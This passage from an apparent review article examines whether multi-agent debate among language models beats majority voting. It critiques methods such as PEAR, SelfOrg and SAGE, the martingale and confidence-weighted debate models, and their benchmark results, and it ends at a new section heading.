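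A more basic limitation is that the score doesn't depend on which agents are right. If agent 3 had been confident and wrong, the router would have sent it to the same four agents. Targeting an agent that is wrong with a confidence of 4 adds nothing to the score, even though that agent needs correcting. If overconfident agents all report 4 or 5, $T$ and $L$ are zero for every graph. The formula uses fixed cut-offs, although Feng and colleagues suggest that PEAR tolerates poor calibration because it compares agents' relative confidence.

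The proofs for PEAR don't establish whether its routing helps. One shows that renaming the agents changes only the names on the graph, a property called permutation equivariance (the "PE" in PEAR). A second shows that averaging a router over all possible renamings, which gives it this property, leaves expected accuracy unchanged if the agents are interchangeable. Another shows that PEAR, at a temperature near zero, maximises a lower bound on the number of corrections in a round. But that proof assumes that a link helps more when it carries confident dissent and less when the critic is unsure or already influential, which is the claim that needs evidence.

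### PEAR's results

Feng and colleagues tested PEAR with five agents, five rounds and two critics per agent. The six models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3 30B-A3B, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Each open model answered 200 questions per benchmark and each closed model 100, with five repetitions.

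PEAR had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the averages over those combinations, with the number of tokens (word fragments read or written) per question.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 55.5% | 800 to 3,100, for both single-model methods |
| Self-consistency | 58.6% | as above |
| Chain | 68.1% | 24,800 |
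| Complete graph | 69.0% | 36,700 |
| Two random critics per agent | 69.0% | about as many as PEAR |
| PEAR | 74.8% | 32,300 |

The paper's text gives different averages, 70.1% for PEAR and 62.0% for the complete graph, which widens the gap from 5.7 points to 8.1. It also reports PEAR gains of 8.0, 9.0 and 9.5 points for Llama on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and MATH-500, but the gains over the best fixed graph in each row are 3.0, 2.0 and 3.0.

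Feng and colleagues also ran two of the models on all the questions in TruthfulQA and MATH-500. PEAR's lead over the best fixed graph was smaller there, between 0.8 and 3.9 points. Their significance tests are hard to rely on. For Llama on MATH-500, the best fixed graph's score is listed as 22.6% in the test, but the chain graph scored 29.0% on the full set, just behind PEAR's 29.8%.

To find out which parts of the score matter, they removed terms and reran the three smaller open models. Average accuracy was 65.7% with all three terms, while the two best pairs, $T$ with $L$ and $I$ with $L$, reached 60.3% and 60.4%. It is odd that a third term adds five points to either pair, and that the full version scores lower here than in the main results, where the same three models average 69.5%. If the two experiments are comparable at all, the best pairs did worse than choosing critics at random,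 which averaged 64.1% on those models.

The changes in each direction are more informative. For the four open models, the researchers measured how often a wrong agent switched to the right answer in a round and how often a right agent abandoned it.

| Method | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 32.6% | 11.8% |
| Two random critics per agent | 31.8% | 11.5% |
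| PEAR | 33.9% | 9.6% |

PEAR produced only slightly more corrections than the complete graph, but about a fifth fewer losses. This is a little surprising, since PEAR routes confident dissent to unsure agents in order to correct them, but in these experiments it did more to protect answers that were already right.

These rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in accuracy. If a share $p$ of agents is right, and the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates are $w$ and $r$, one round changes that share by

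$$(1-p)\,w - p\,r$$

The change is positive as long as fewer than 78% of agents are right with PEAR's rates, or fewer than 73% with the complete graph's. Above that limit, so few agents are wrong that losses outnumber corrections. The real limit must vary by benchmark, because PEAR reached about 95% on GSM8K. Still, the gains and losses didn't cancel out in these experiments, although the martingale argument for voting implies that they should on average.

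### Would more samples have done as well?

Feng and colleagues conclude from self-consistency's weak scores that PEAR's gains come from communication and not from extra samples. The comparison can't support this, because self-consistency had at most a tenth of PEAR's tokens. If one solution uses as many tokens as the low end of the single-model range, PEAR's budget was enough for about 40 samples, as many as in the original self-consistency experiment, while self-consistency's budget here was enough for about four.

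The comparison with random critics is much fairer, because both methods have the same number of links and use about the same amount of compute. So PEAR gives better evidence that it matters who criticises whom than that criticism is worth the extra compute.

There is some evidence that the rounds themselves helped. With Qwen2.5 14B on MATH-500, the group's majority vote was right 28.4% of the time at round 1 and 48.5% at round 5. Counting five answers instead of one can't explain that rise. But 28.4% is a remarkably low starting point, and the single-model scores in the same experiment are low too:

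- Qwen2.5 14B scored 25.5% on MATH-500 with one answer. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model with about a ninth as many parameters, scored 72.1% on problems from the same collection.
- On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B scored 44.0% with one answer. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured 61.8% for the same model.

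Five 14B agents that criticised one another for five rounds did worse on competition mathematics than one call to the 1.5B model in another experiment. The experiments used different question samples and prompts, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

PEAR's settings suggest two reasons. Each call could generate at most 512 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the other two papers, and a worked solution to a competition problem can easily run longer. The prompt also puts the answer first, then the confidence, then the reasoning, so an agent that follows this order answers before it has worked on the problem. In the next round it can read its own reasoning, notice that the answer doesn't match, and correct it without help from other agents. This format could produce errors like the one in the accounting example, where a correct calculation appeared next to the wrong letter.

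Part of the improvement from round to round may therefore come from additional reasoning. Feng and colleagues didn't include the obvious control, an agent that revises its own answer five times without receiving critiques. On MMLU-Pro, PEAR raised Qwen2.5 14B from 44.0% to 66.5%, a difference of 22.5 points. The gain would be 4.7 points if measured from the 61.8% that Tastan and colleagues found for the model alone.

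### Routing from the agents that agree

Tastan and colleagues also choose a new graph each round, but on nearly the opposite principle. Their system, SelfOrg, doesn't ask agents for their confidence. A small separate model converts each response into a vector $r_n$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then estimates an agent's contribution by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the group's average:

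$$\psi_n = \cos(r_n, \bar{r})$$

This is a substitute that takes less computation than the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player adds to a team, averaged over all the teams it could join. Links run from agents with higher contributions to agents with lower ones if their responses are similar enough, and each agent reads at most two others. The agents send each other complete solutions, without separate critiques. After at most three rounds, the system returns the response closest to a weighted average of all the responses.

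PEAR rewards links between agents that disagree. SelfOrg instead links agents whose responses are similar and lets those with the most typical responses lead, so a lone agent with an unusual but correct solution would have little influence. Like voting, SelfOrg assumes that correct answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do.

According to Tastan and colleagues, two independent agents that are each right with probability $p$ are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a wrong one if no single wrong answer has a probability above $p^2/(1-p)$. This always holds for agents that are right half the time. For agents that are right 30% of the time, the limit is 13%. If the three wrong options on a four-option question split the other 70% evenly, each has a probability of about 23%. Two such agents would agree on a wrong answer 16% of the time and on the right one 9% of the time.

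The condition is easier to meet when the answer is a number. Over 100 runs on one arithmetic problem, Qwen2.5 1.5B repeatedly gave the right answer, while its wrong answers were spread over 26 different values. When an agent received the solution of the agent with the highest contribution, its chance of solving the task rose from 49% to 69%. Communication helped, but an agent that merely copied a better solution would have improved too.

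With four or five agents, SelfOrg beat a single call to Qwen2.5 1.5B by an average of 3.8 points over seven benchmarks. The gain generally shrank as models got larger. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, SelfOrg gained 7.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 8.3 at 3 billion, but at 72 billion it scored 0.4 points lower than a single call. Tastan and colleagues didn't compare SelfOrg with self-consistency, so a plain vote among sampled answers might have produced the same gains.

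A later test was less favourable to SelfOrg. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (September 2026), whose authors include two of SelfOrg's three designers, reran SelfOrg on six benchmarks with different prompts and settings. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, SelfOrg averaged 53.1% and a single call 53.6%. None of the four existing multi-agent methods in the test beat the single call with that model. With Ministral 3 3B, all four did, and SelfOrg's lead over the single call was 5.5 points.

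The single-call baseline differed between the two papers by more than any of these gains. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 49.2% on the MATH benchmark in the first and 72.1% in the second.

The newer paper's own system, SAGE, combines review with several other steps:

1. Four agents with different roles answer the question. Each gets a score for how many agents share its answer, plus a bonus if it reaches the same answer again after restarting from the first 60% of its response.
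2. The system pairs high-scoring agents with low-scoring ones. Both agents in a pair read both solutions, and each decides whether to keep its own or edit it. Review therefore runs in both directions, so a low scorer can correct a high scorer.
3. The agent with the best-supported review becomes the "strategy donor". The other agents rewrite their own instructions to include its general approach, without seeing the problem or any solution while they do so.
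4. For up to three rounds, agents revise after reading at most two higher-scoring agents.
5. A vote combines the first answers, the best reviews and the answers from every round, with extra weight for the leading agent at each stage.

SAGE reports an average of 58.3% with Qwen2.5 1.5B and 75.1% with Ministral 3 3B, 4.7 and 7.5 points above a single call. Removing the rewritten instructions lowered the score by about 2 points on each model. The rest of the gain could come from the reviews, the rounds of revision, or the extra answers, since the final vote can count up to 20 of them. The main comparison doesn't include self-consistency, so it can't separate these explanations.

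SAGE's benefits also depend on the task. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, SAGE beat a single call by 1.2 to 5.0 points at every size of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, SAGE did worse than a single call at 3 and 32 billion parameters.

### A theorem that debate beats voting

A general proof would make these uneven comparisons matter less. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers one, a theorem that a group's answer after debate is more likely to be right than a majority vote on its first answers.

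In their model, every question has one true "concept", roughly the right way to understand it. Each agent assigns probabilities to the possible concepts and updates them by Bayes' rule after reading the other responses. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- An agent that adopts the true concept is more likely to answer correctly than one that adopts any other.
- The question itself is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
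- No agent rules out any concept at the start.
- Other agents' responses affect an agent only by changing its beliefs about the concept.
- Once the concept is fixed, the responses are independent of one another.
- At least one first response fits the true concept better than any other concept.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because after the first round every agent has read the others' responses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases would violate it.

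Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument has two gaps. First, the proof relies on one good first response being enough to raise the group's average accuracy in every round, but Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the evidence from every response, including the bad ones. If one response favours the true concept by 2 to 1 and six others favour the same wrong concept by 2 to 1, the odds on the true concept are multiplied by 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32, and the agents become more confident in the wrong concept. Second, the supporting theorem shows only that a group does better with a good response than without one, not that the group improves over time.

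The other gap is that the proof treats the accuracy of the first majority vote as about equal to the agents' average accuracy, with a small error that becomes negligible in large groups. For independent agents that are usually right, this error grows with the size of the group. If seven agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time. With 101 agents, it is right about 98% of the time. The proof therefore neglects the gain from voting, which is 11 points with seven agents and about 38 with 101.

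The gap matters because debate tends to produce agreement. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the seven agents were usually all right or all wrong by round 2. Once agents are unanimous, a vote among them is no more accurate than any one of them. For seven independent agents that start at 60% accuracy, the theorem shows at most that debate raises their average accuracy above 60%, but the average would have to exceed 71% to beat a majority vote taken before the debate.

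The same paper's experiments use a better baseline than those for PEAR, SelfOrg or SAGE, because they compare debate with a majority vote among the same number of agents. Seven copies of a model judged answers or claims for up to ten rounds. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate beat the vote in 15, tied in one and lost in six. The average gain was only 0.3 points because some of the losses were large. For example, debate lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 81.8% to 74.0% when it judged whether statements about sports were plausible.

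Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate model on five of the six benchmarks, gained on all six, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Critique works only if agents can tell valid corrections from invalid ones, and a stronger model may be better at this. But most of Gemini's gains are smaller than the standard errors, which range from about 2 to 6 points, and no other model in the experiment gained on every benchmark.

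## The view that voting does the work

In the judging experiments above, debate beat a majority vote by an average of 0.3 points. Choi and colleagues, who published a case for voting in August 2025, would have expected a gap of about that size. In their mathematical model, debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged, and in their experiments, a vote on the first answers did about as well as debate or better.

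### Agents that only count answers

In the model, a question has $K$ possible answers and answer 1 is right. Agent $i$ holds a belief in round $t$, which is a list of $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha_{i,t}^{(K)}$ that work like counts of evidence. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is centred on the proportions in its belief, and then draws an answer from those probabilities. The two draws represent the way a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaged over both, the agent's chance of being right is

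$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}}{A_{i,t}}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$$

To revise, the agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time it appears. An agent with counts (3, 2) that reads four right answers and one wrong one ends with (7, 3), so its chance of being right rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The same five answers shift an agent with larger counts less. With counts of (30, 20), its chance also starts at 0.6 but rises only to 0.62.

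Suppose agent $i$ reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. Its new chance of being right is

$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t-1}^{(1)} + c}{A_{i,t-1} + n}$$

Each agent $j$ that it reads is right with probability $p_{j,t-1}$, so the expected value of $c$ is the sum of those probabilities. If they average out to the agent's own $p_{i,t-1}$, the sum is $n\,p_{i,t-1}$. By definition, $\alpha_{i,t-1}^{(1)}$ equals $A_{i,t-1}\,p_{i,t-1}$. Substituting both gives

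$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t}] = \frac{A_{i,t-1}\,p_{i,t-1} + n\,p_{i,t-1}}{A_{i,t-1} + n} = p_{i,t-1}$$

A *martingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The agent's belief can change a lot in any one debate, but over many debates the rises and falls cancel out.

The proof's one explicit condition is that each agent has the same average belief as the agents it reads. Copies of one model on a complete graph always meet this condition, because they start with the same belief and read the same answers. The more important assumption is in the update rule, which adds one count for each answer, right or wrong, whatever argument comes with it.

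### Five agents and one round

If five agents, each connected to all the others, start with counts (3, 2) on a two-option question, each is right with probability 0.6, and a vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five have the same new belief, which depends on how many first answers were right.

| Right first answers | Probability | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
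|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, as the theorem requires. Weighting the last column the same way gives 66.7%, so the vote is slightly less accurate after a round of debate than before it. The round changes the group's answer from wrong to right 14.1% of the time and from right to wrong 15.6% of the time. After a second round, the vote is right 66.2% of the time.

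The vote becomes less accurate, even though no individual agent does on average, because the agents now share evidence. If most of the first answers were wrong, all five agents have moved in the wrong direction together, and their errors are less likely to cancel out.

By the same arithmetic, a group loses accuracy when it lets one agent decide. An agent that reads all five answers and then gives its own is right 60% of the time, the same as if it had read nothing, while a majority vote over those five answers is right 68.3% of the time.

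### What a vote can guarantee

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for voting. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. If $N$ agents answer independently and $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{vote is right}) \geq 1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, -\, 1\right)^2}$$

This bound approaches 1 as the group grows, even when each agent is right much less than half the time, as long as no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The bound is nearly useless for groups of realistic size. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.2 and $K$ is 2, so the bound applies only to groups of more than 50 agents. With 101 agents it guarantees 16%, but the true figure is about 98%. A second bound, for agents that are right more than half the time, has no minimum group size but guarantees only 10% for the five agents above.

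The proof also assumes that the right answer is the most likely one. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) objects that language models learn from similar text and therefore make correlated errors, so majorities outvote correct minorities. Copies of one model answer a given question independently before they talk, but they answer from the same belief, so a vote among them, like self-consistency, tends to fail on questions the model usually gets wrong. The researchers trained a small classifier on debate logs to decide when to overturn the majority, and 81.2% of its reversals were right, so the logs contain useful information that a vote discards.

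### Other graphs and unlike agents

The martingale condition can fail when agents are connected in a line or ring. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, three agents with counts (1, 1) form a line, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After one round, their beliefs in the correct answer are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three agents, whose average belief is 0.383, below its own 0.4, so its belief should fall slightly on average in the next round.

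When the agents are copies of one model, each one's expected accuracy, calculated before the debate begins, is the same whichever agents read each other's answers. An agent's new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the answers it reads, and the weights depend only on the communication graph and the round. If every agent starts at 0.6, each one's expected accuracy in any later round is therefore also 0.6. A line or ring can change that expectation only once some answers are known.

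Agents that start with different beliefs are a more serious complication, since an agent that puts 0.9 on the right answer should expect to lose accuracy by reading the answers of agents that put 0.5 on it. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if the agents are fully connected and have equal total counts. If the totals differ, the expected average can rise or fall. Suppose one agent has counts of 9 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and another has counts of 1 and 1, so their beliefs average 0.70. After each reads both answers, their expected average is 0.73, because the more accurate agent has the larger total and so its belief moves less. If the second agent had counts of 50 and 50, the average would fall to 0.69. So even agents that only count answers can gain accuracy from talking, if the more accurate ones also change their beliefs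 less. Zhu and colleagues use a similar idea when they weight answers by confidence.

### Votes against debates on seven benchmarks

In the main experiments, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from seven benchmarks: simple arithmetic, GSM8K, professional medicine and formal logic from MMLU, sentence completion (HellaSwag), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts (HH-RLHF). Each benchmark supplied 100 to 300 questions. In the centralised design, a central agent reads the others' responses and writes the updated response each round. The figures below are averages over the benchmarks for debates of 2, 3 and 5 rounds, in that order.

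| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Complete graph | 73.8%, 71.1%, 70.5% | 69.3%, 67.9%, 67.6% |
| Ring | 73.3%, 72.2%, 71.6% | 69.9%, 67.9%, 67.5% |
| Centralised | 65.5%, 66.1%, 66.7% | 60.9%, 60.5%, 56.7% |

Voting had the best average in every comparison and used fewer calls to the model. Longer debates mostly did worse, as Kaesberg had found with Llama 3 in 2024. Centralised debate did worse than a single agent.

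These averages make debate look worse than it was on most of the benchmarks. With Qwen, the vote scored 99.0% on arithmetic, against 76.0% for two rounds on the complete graph and 43.0% for two centralised rounds. The vote also had a clear lead on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds on the complete graph averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, with centralised debate about half a point behind the vote. With Llama, the vote's advantage was spread more evenly across the benchmarks, and it still led the complete graph by 1.4 points on those five.

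The gap was smaller with stronger models. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate on the complete graph. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, one round of debate scored between 1.0 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the vote.

Whether debate or the vote scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from each response. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction code from the original 2023 debate experiments on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format and had the program look for that format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from agents writing answers that were easier for a program to find.

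Debate slightly outperformed voting when agents had roles suited to a medical exam. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer and tested them on the 272 professional medicine questions. Voting scored 82.4%, and two rounds of debate on the complete graph scored 84.2%. The difference of five questions is weak evidence for debate, and the roles also improved the voting score, which was 79.4% without them. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician and a lawyer scored 93.7% with voting and 80.3% after two rounds of debate.

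### Pushing the debate towards right answers

If neutral debate doesn't improve answers on average, a rule that favours right answers should help. Choi and colleagues tried three such rules with Qwen2.5-7B. The first locks an agent's answer as soon as it is right. Since this requires the answer key, they present it as an upper bound. The second lets an agent keep its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the third, each agent adopts the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise generates a new answer.

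After five rounds on the complete graph, locking averaged 82.9% accuracy, keeping majority answers 75.2%, and adopting them 75.8%. Plain debate averaged 70.8% in this comparison, while a vote before the debate had reached 76.9%. The two majority rules therefore recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost in debate.

Locking can raise accuracy through luck as well as persuasion, because each new answer is another chance to be right and later answers can't undo a correct one. Even agents that guessed at random would gain from it. On HH-RLHF, whose questions have two options, locking raised accuracy to 59.7%, from 50.7% with plain debate.

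### Is a flat average enough?

As evidence for the martingale, Choi and colleagues plot the agents' average accuracy by round, and most of the lines are nearly flat. But the plot starts at round 1, after the agents have read one another's first answers, so it leaves out an exchange that the theorem should also cover. Single-agent accuracy gives a rough baseline for that exchange. Compared with this baseline, Qwen's average fell in the first round from 81.4% to 54.0% on arithmetic and from 87.1% to 77.4% on GSM8K, while Llama's rose from 44.4% to 50.6% on HH-RLHF.

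These changes are too large to be random drift. Something in the debate prompt seems to have made Qwen worse at arithmetic. Voting's lead with that model comes from the arithmetic and GSM8K results, so it may be due more to the prompt than to debate in general.

A more direct test supports the theorem better. Choi and colleagues took agents connected in a ring partway through a debate about formal logic, ran the next round five times, and compared average accuracy before and after. The largest difference across three rounds and two models was 2.3 points, but the test used only one benchmark with 126 questions.

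Even if average accuracy didn't change at all during debate, that wouldn't show that agents count answers. Suppose each agent copies the last answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. Average accuracy stays at 60% in the worked example, but the agents eventually all agree, and their shared answer is right only 60% of the time. The group loses the entire gain from voting, whereas in the counting model it loses only a couple of points. Average accuracy could also stay the same if useful reasoning on some questions offset harmful persuasion on others. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports such a pattern in open models, where debate was only slightly ahead of voting and many wins and losses cancelled out.

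These explanations are easier to tell apart by how fast groups agree. Under the counting rule, three agents with counts (3, 2) give the same answer 28% of the time at first and 37% of the time after twelve rounds. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran Choi and colleagues' protocol for twelve rounds with three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% ended unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents revised alone for twelve rounds. Real agents give way to one another much more readily than the counting rule predicts.

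This destroys most of the independence that a vote depends on. If the correctness of three agents has correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent voters. After twelve rounds, Batra and colleagues' debating agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters on questions they had first disagreed about, and agents that revised alone were worth between 1.70 and 2.10.

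### Do agents weigh reasons?

The counting model leaves no role for arguments, but arguments do influence agents. Batra and colleagues showed agents a disagreeing peer's answer without its reasoning, or the reasoning without the final answer line. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect on the agent's preference in Qwen3.5-9B and 60% in Gemma. Agents also don't weigh every answer equally. All three models favoured the same text more when it was labelled as the agent's own earlier response.

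Agents can be moved by reasoning without judging it well. To test whether they can judge it, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, collected right and wrong solutions from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the solutions for length. Correct reasoning left agents more favourable to the right answer than wrong reasoning did, for both Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B and on both sets of questions. The smallest difference was 2.0 in natural-log odds, which means the odds on the right answer were about seven times as high after correct reasoning as after wrong reasoning. These agents could tell good reasoning from bad to some extent, which is impossible under the update rule.

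Zhao and colleagues keep the counting model as a baseline and add extra counts for the evidence behind each answer. An agent's belief in the right answer then rises only if that answer's share of the extra counts is larger than its present probability. Suppose an agent has counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, and arguments add two counts to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. The right answer's share of the extra counts is 67%, above its present probability of 60%, so its probability rises to 8/13, or 62%. If the arguments added one count to each answer, the right answer's share would be only 50%, and its probability would fall to 7/12, or 58%.

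This also explains how Choi and colleagues' theorem can coexist with Hu and colleagues' opposing theorem that debate beats voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats the two results as complementary. Choi and colleagues assume that answers are interchangeable votes, while Hu and colleagues assume that responses carry evidence about the right way to understand the question. The experiments with stripped reasoning support the second assumption, at least for these models, but don't show that the evidence is strong enough for debate to beat voting.

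### Newer models and equal budgets

The practical advice to vote has held up better than the theorem. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They compared debate with a vote among nine independent samples. Debate also used nine responses, because three agents each gave a first answer and then debated for two more rounds. On 100 questions each from arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a single agent averaged 80.4% accuracy, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because agents read one another's responses.

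Agents corrected an error in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right answer in 4.0%. These changes would have cancelled out on average if each agent's accuracy were a martingale. The net gain doesn't prove that the agents reasoned well, because conformity can also produce one. If all five agents in the worked example adopted the majority's initial answer, each agent's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, which is the accuracy the group already had by voting before the discussion.

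Ferreira and colleagues nearly reported a false result themselves. In their first runs, debate scored 1.8 points below a vote of the same size. Long debates had exceeded the amount of text some models could handle, so agents returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. When the researchers raised the limit for those models, the gap shrank to 0.1 points.

Debate also did worse than voting when teams combined different models. Across 80 teams of three models, debate scored an average of 1.0 points lower than a vote among samples from the same three models. A plain vote is impossible for biographies because no two match exactly, so the researchers pooled nine independently written texts. Of the claims that judges could check, 64.6% were right with pooling, compared with 55.6% after debate.

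Other comparisons favour debate slightly, but usually give it more computation or leave the result within chance:

- Batra and colleagues found debate 1.2 points ahead of a vote on the first three answers with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, and an inconclusive 0.5 points ahead with Llama. When they compared it with a vote among agents that had revised alone for as many rounds, the gains for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive too.
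- Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared three agents debating for two rounds with a vote among five samples on seven sets of questions. Debate averaged 0.5 to 1.3 points more with four models, including Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini, and 0.2 points less with InternLM3 8B.
- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a workshop study in which debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points at equal compute, within the study's stated uncertainty. In the same study, a single call to a 70B model beat every arrangement of the 8B model from its family.

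Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report in *The Cost of Consensus* that debate among 7–8B models did no better than self-correction by agents working alone, and sometimes did worse.

The best case for debate comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave four agents and a 20-sample vote matched budgets. Plain debate averaged 74.8% to the vote's 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo 3 7B. Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from 60 questions about moral disputes, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead is 0.8 points. Debate's lead with OLMo doesn't depend on those questions, but debate lost to the vote on both sets of maths problems.

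Zhao and colleagues also split debate's gain over a vote on the first answers into parts:

$$\text{gain} = h\,r + m\,e - v\,d$$

Here $h$ is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote misses it, and $r$ is how often debate recovers it. $m$ is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and $e$ is how often debate finds it. $v$ is the share on which the vote is right, and $d$ is how often debate replaces that answer with a wrong one. When $h$ is large, debate can improve on the vote, but agents must also recognise the right answer and keep most of the answers the vote got right. On competition maths with OLMo 3 7B, the right answer was present but outvoted on 3.3% to 6.3% of questions in the four groups Zhao and colleagues tested, yet all four were less accurate after debate than in their first vote.

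## The view that confidence gives deliberation a direction

In Choi and colleagues' model, every answer an agent reads adds one count, whether its author guessed or checked every step. In January 2026, Zhu and colleagues made the size of the count depend on stated confidence. If right answers then carry more weight than wrong ones on average, expected belief in the right answer rises each round instead of staying the same.

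### Counts with weights

Suppose an agent has $\alpha$ counts for the right answer out of a total of $A$, so its belief is $p = \alpha/A$. It reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. Each right answer now adds $a$ counts and each wrong answer adds $b$, so the new belief is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha + ac}{A + ac + b(n-c)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the average of $p'$ is $p$, which is the martingale result. If $a$ is larger, the right answer gets an extra $(a-b)c$ compared with the case where both weights equal $b$. This adds the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction smaller than 1, which makes the fraction larger, so the average of $p'$ is above $p$. If $b$ is larger, the same argument applies to the wrong answers, and expected belief in the right one falls.

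The five agents from the previous example start with counts (3, 2), so each is right with probability 0.6. Suppose right answers have weight 1.5 and wrong ones have weight 1. If three of the five first answers are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 7.5/11.5, or 0.652, whereas equal weights would have left it at 0.6. Averaged over all possible sets of first answers, the new belief is 0.647. If wrong answers have weight 1.5 and right ones have weight 1, that average is 0.552.

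| Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Expected belief after one round | Plain vote after one round | Weighted vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.647 | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.552 | 58.5% | 51.0% |

The last column shows a weighted vote without discussion, which adds up the weights behind each first answer and breaks ties with a coin toss. This vote does better than the round of discussion when the weights are helpful and worse when they are misleading. So in this model the direction comes from the confidence scores, and a group could use them without talking. Zhu and colleagues conclude that weighted debate can do better than an unweighted vote, which is true in the second row, but a weighted vote is the more demanding comparison.

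### What the proof assumes

Zhu and colleagues prove the rise for identical agents on a complete graph. They assume that the right answer's expected share of an agent's confidence is never smaller than the agent's chance of being right, and is sometimes larger. This amounts to assuming that an agent is, on average, at least as confident when it is right as when it is wrong.

The proof has a small gap because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, and these can differ when weights vary. Suppose wrong answers always weigh 0.54, while right answers weigh 1 or 0.1 equally often, for an average of 0.55. The assumption holds, yet expected belief in the five-agent example falls from 0.600 to 0.598. If wrong answers weigh 0.5 instead, expected belief rises to 0.603. The theorem is therefore not true as stated, though in this example its conclusion holds once right answers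 have a modest advantage.

A bigger problem is that the assumption has to hold for the question under discussion, whereas calibration describes an average over many questions. A model can be well calibrated because it is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones, yet still be more confident in the wrong answer to a particular trick question. If the agents are right only 40% of the time on that question and their wrong answers weigh 1.5, expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.353. Confidence may track how popular an answer is instead of whether it is true, in which case weighting by confidence amplifies the popular answer.

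### Pairs of people

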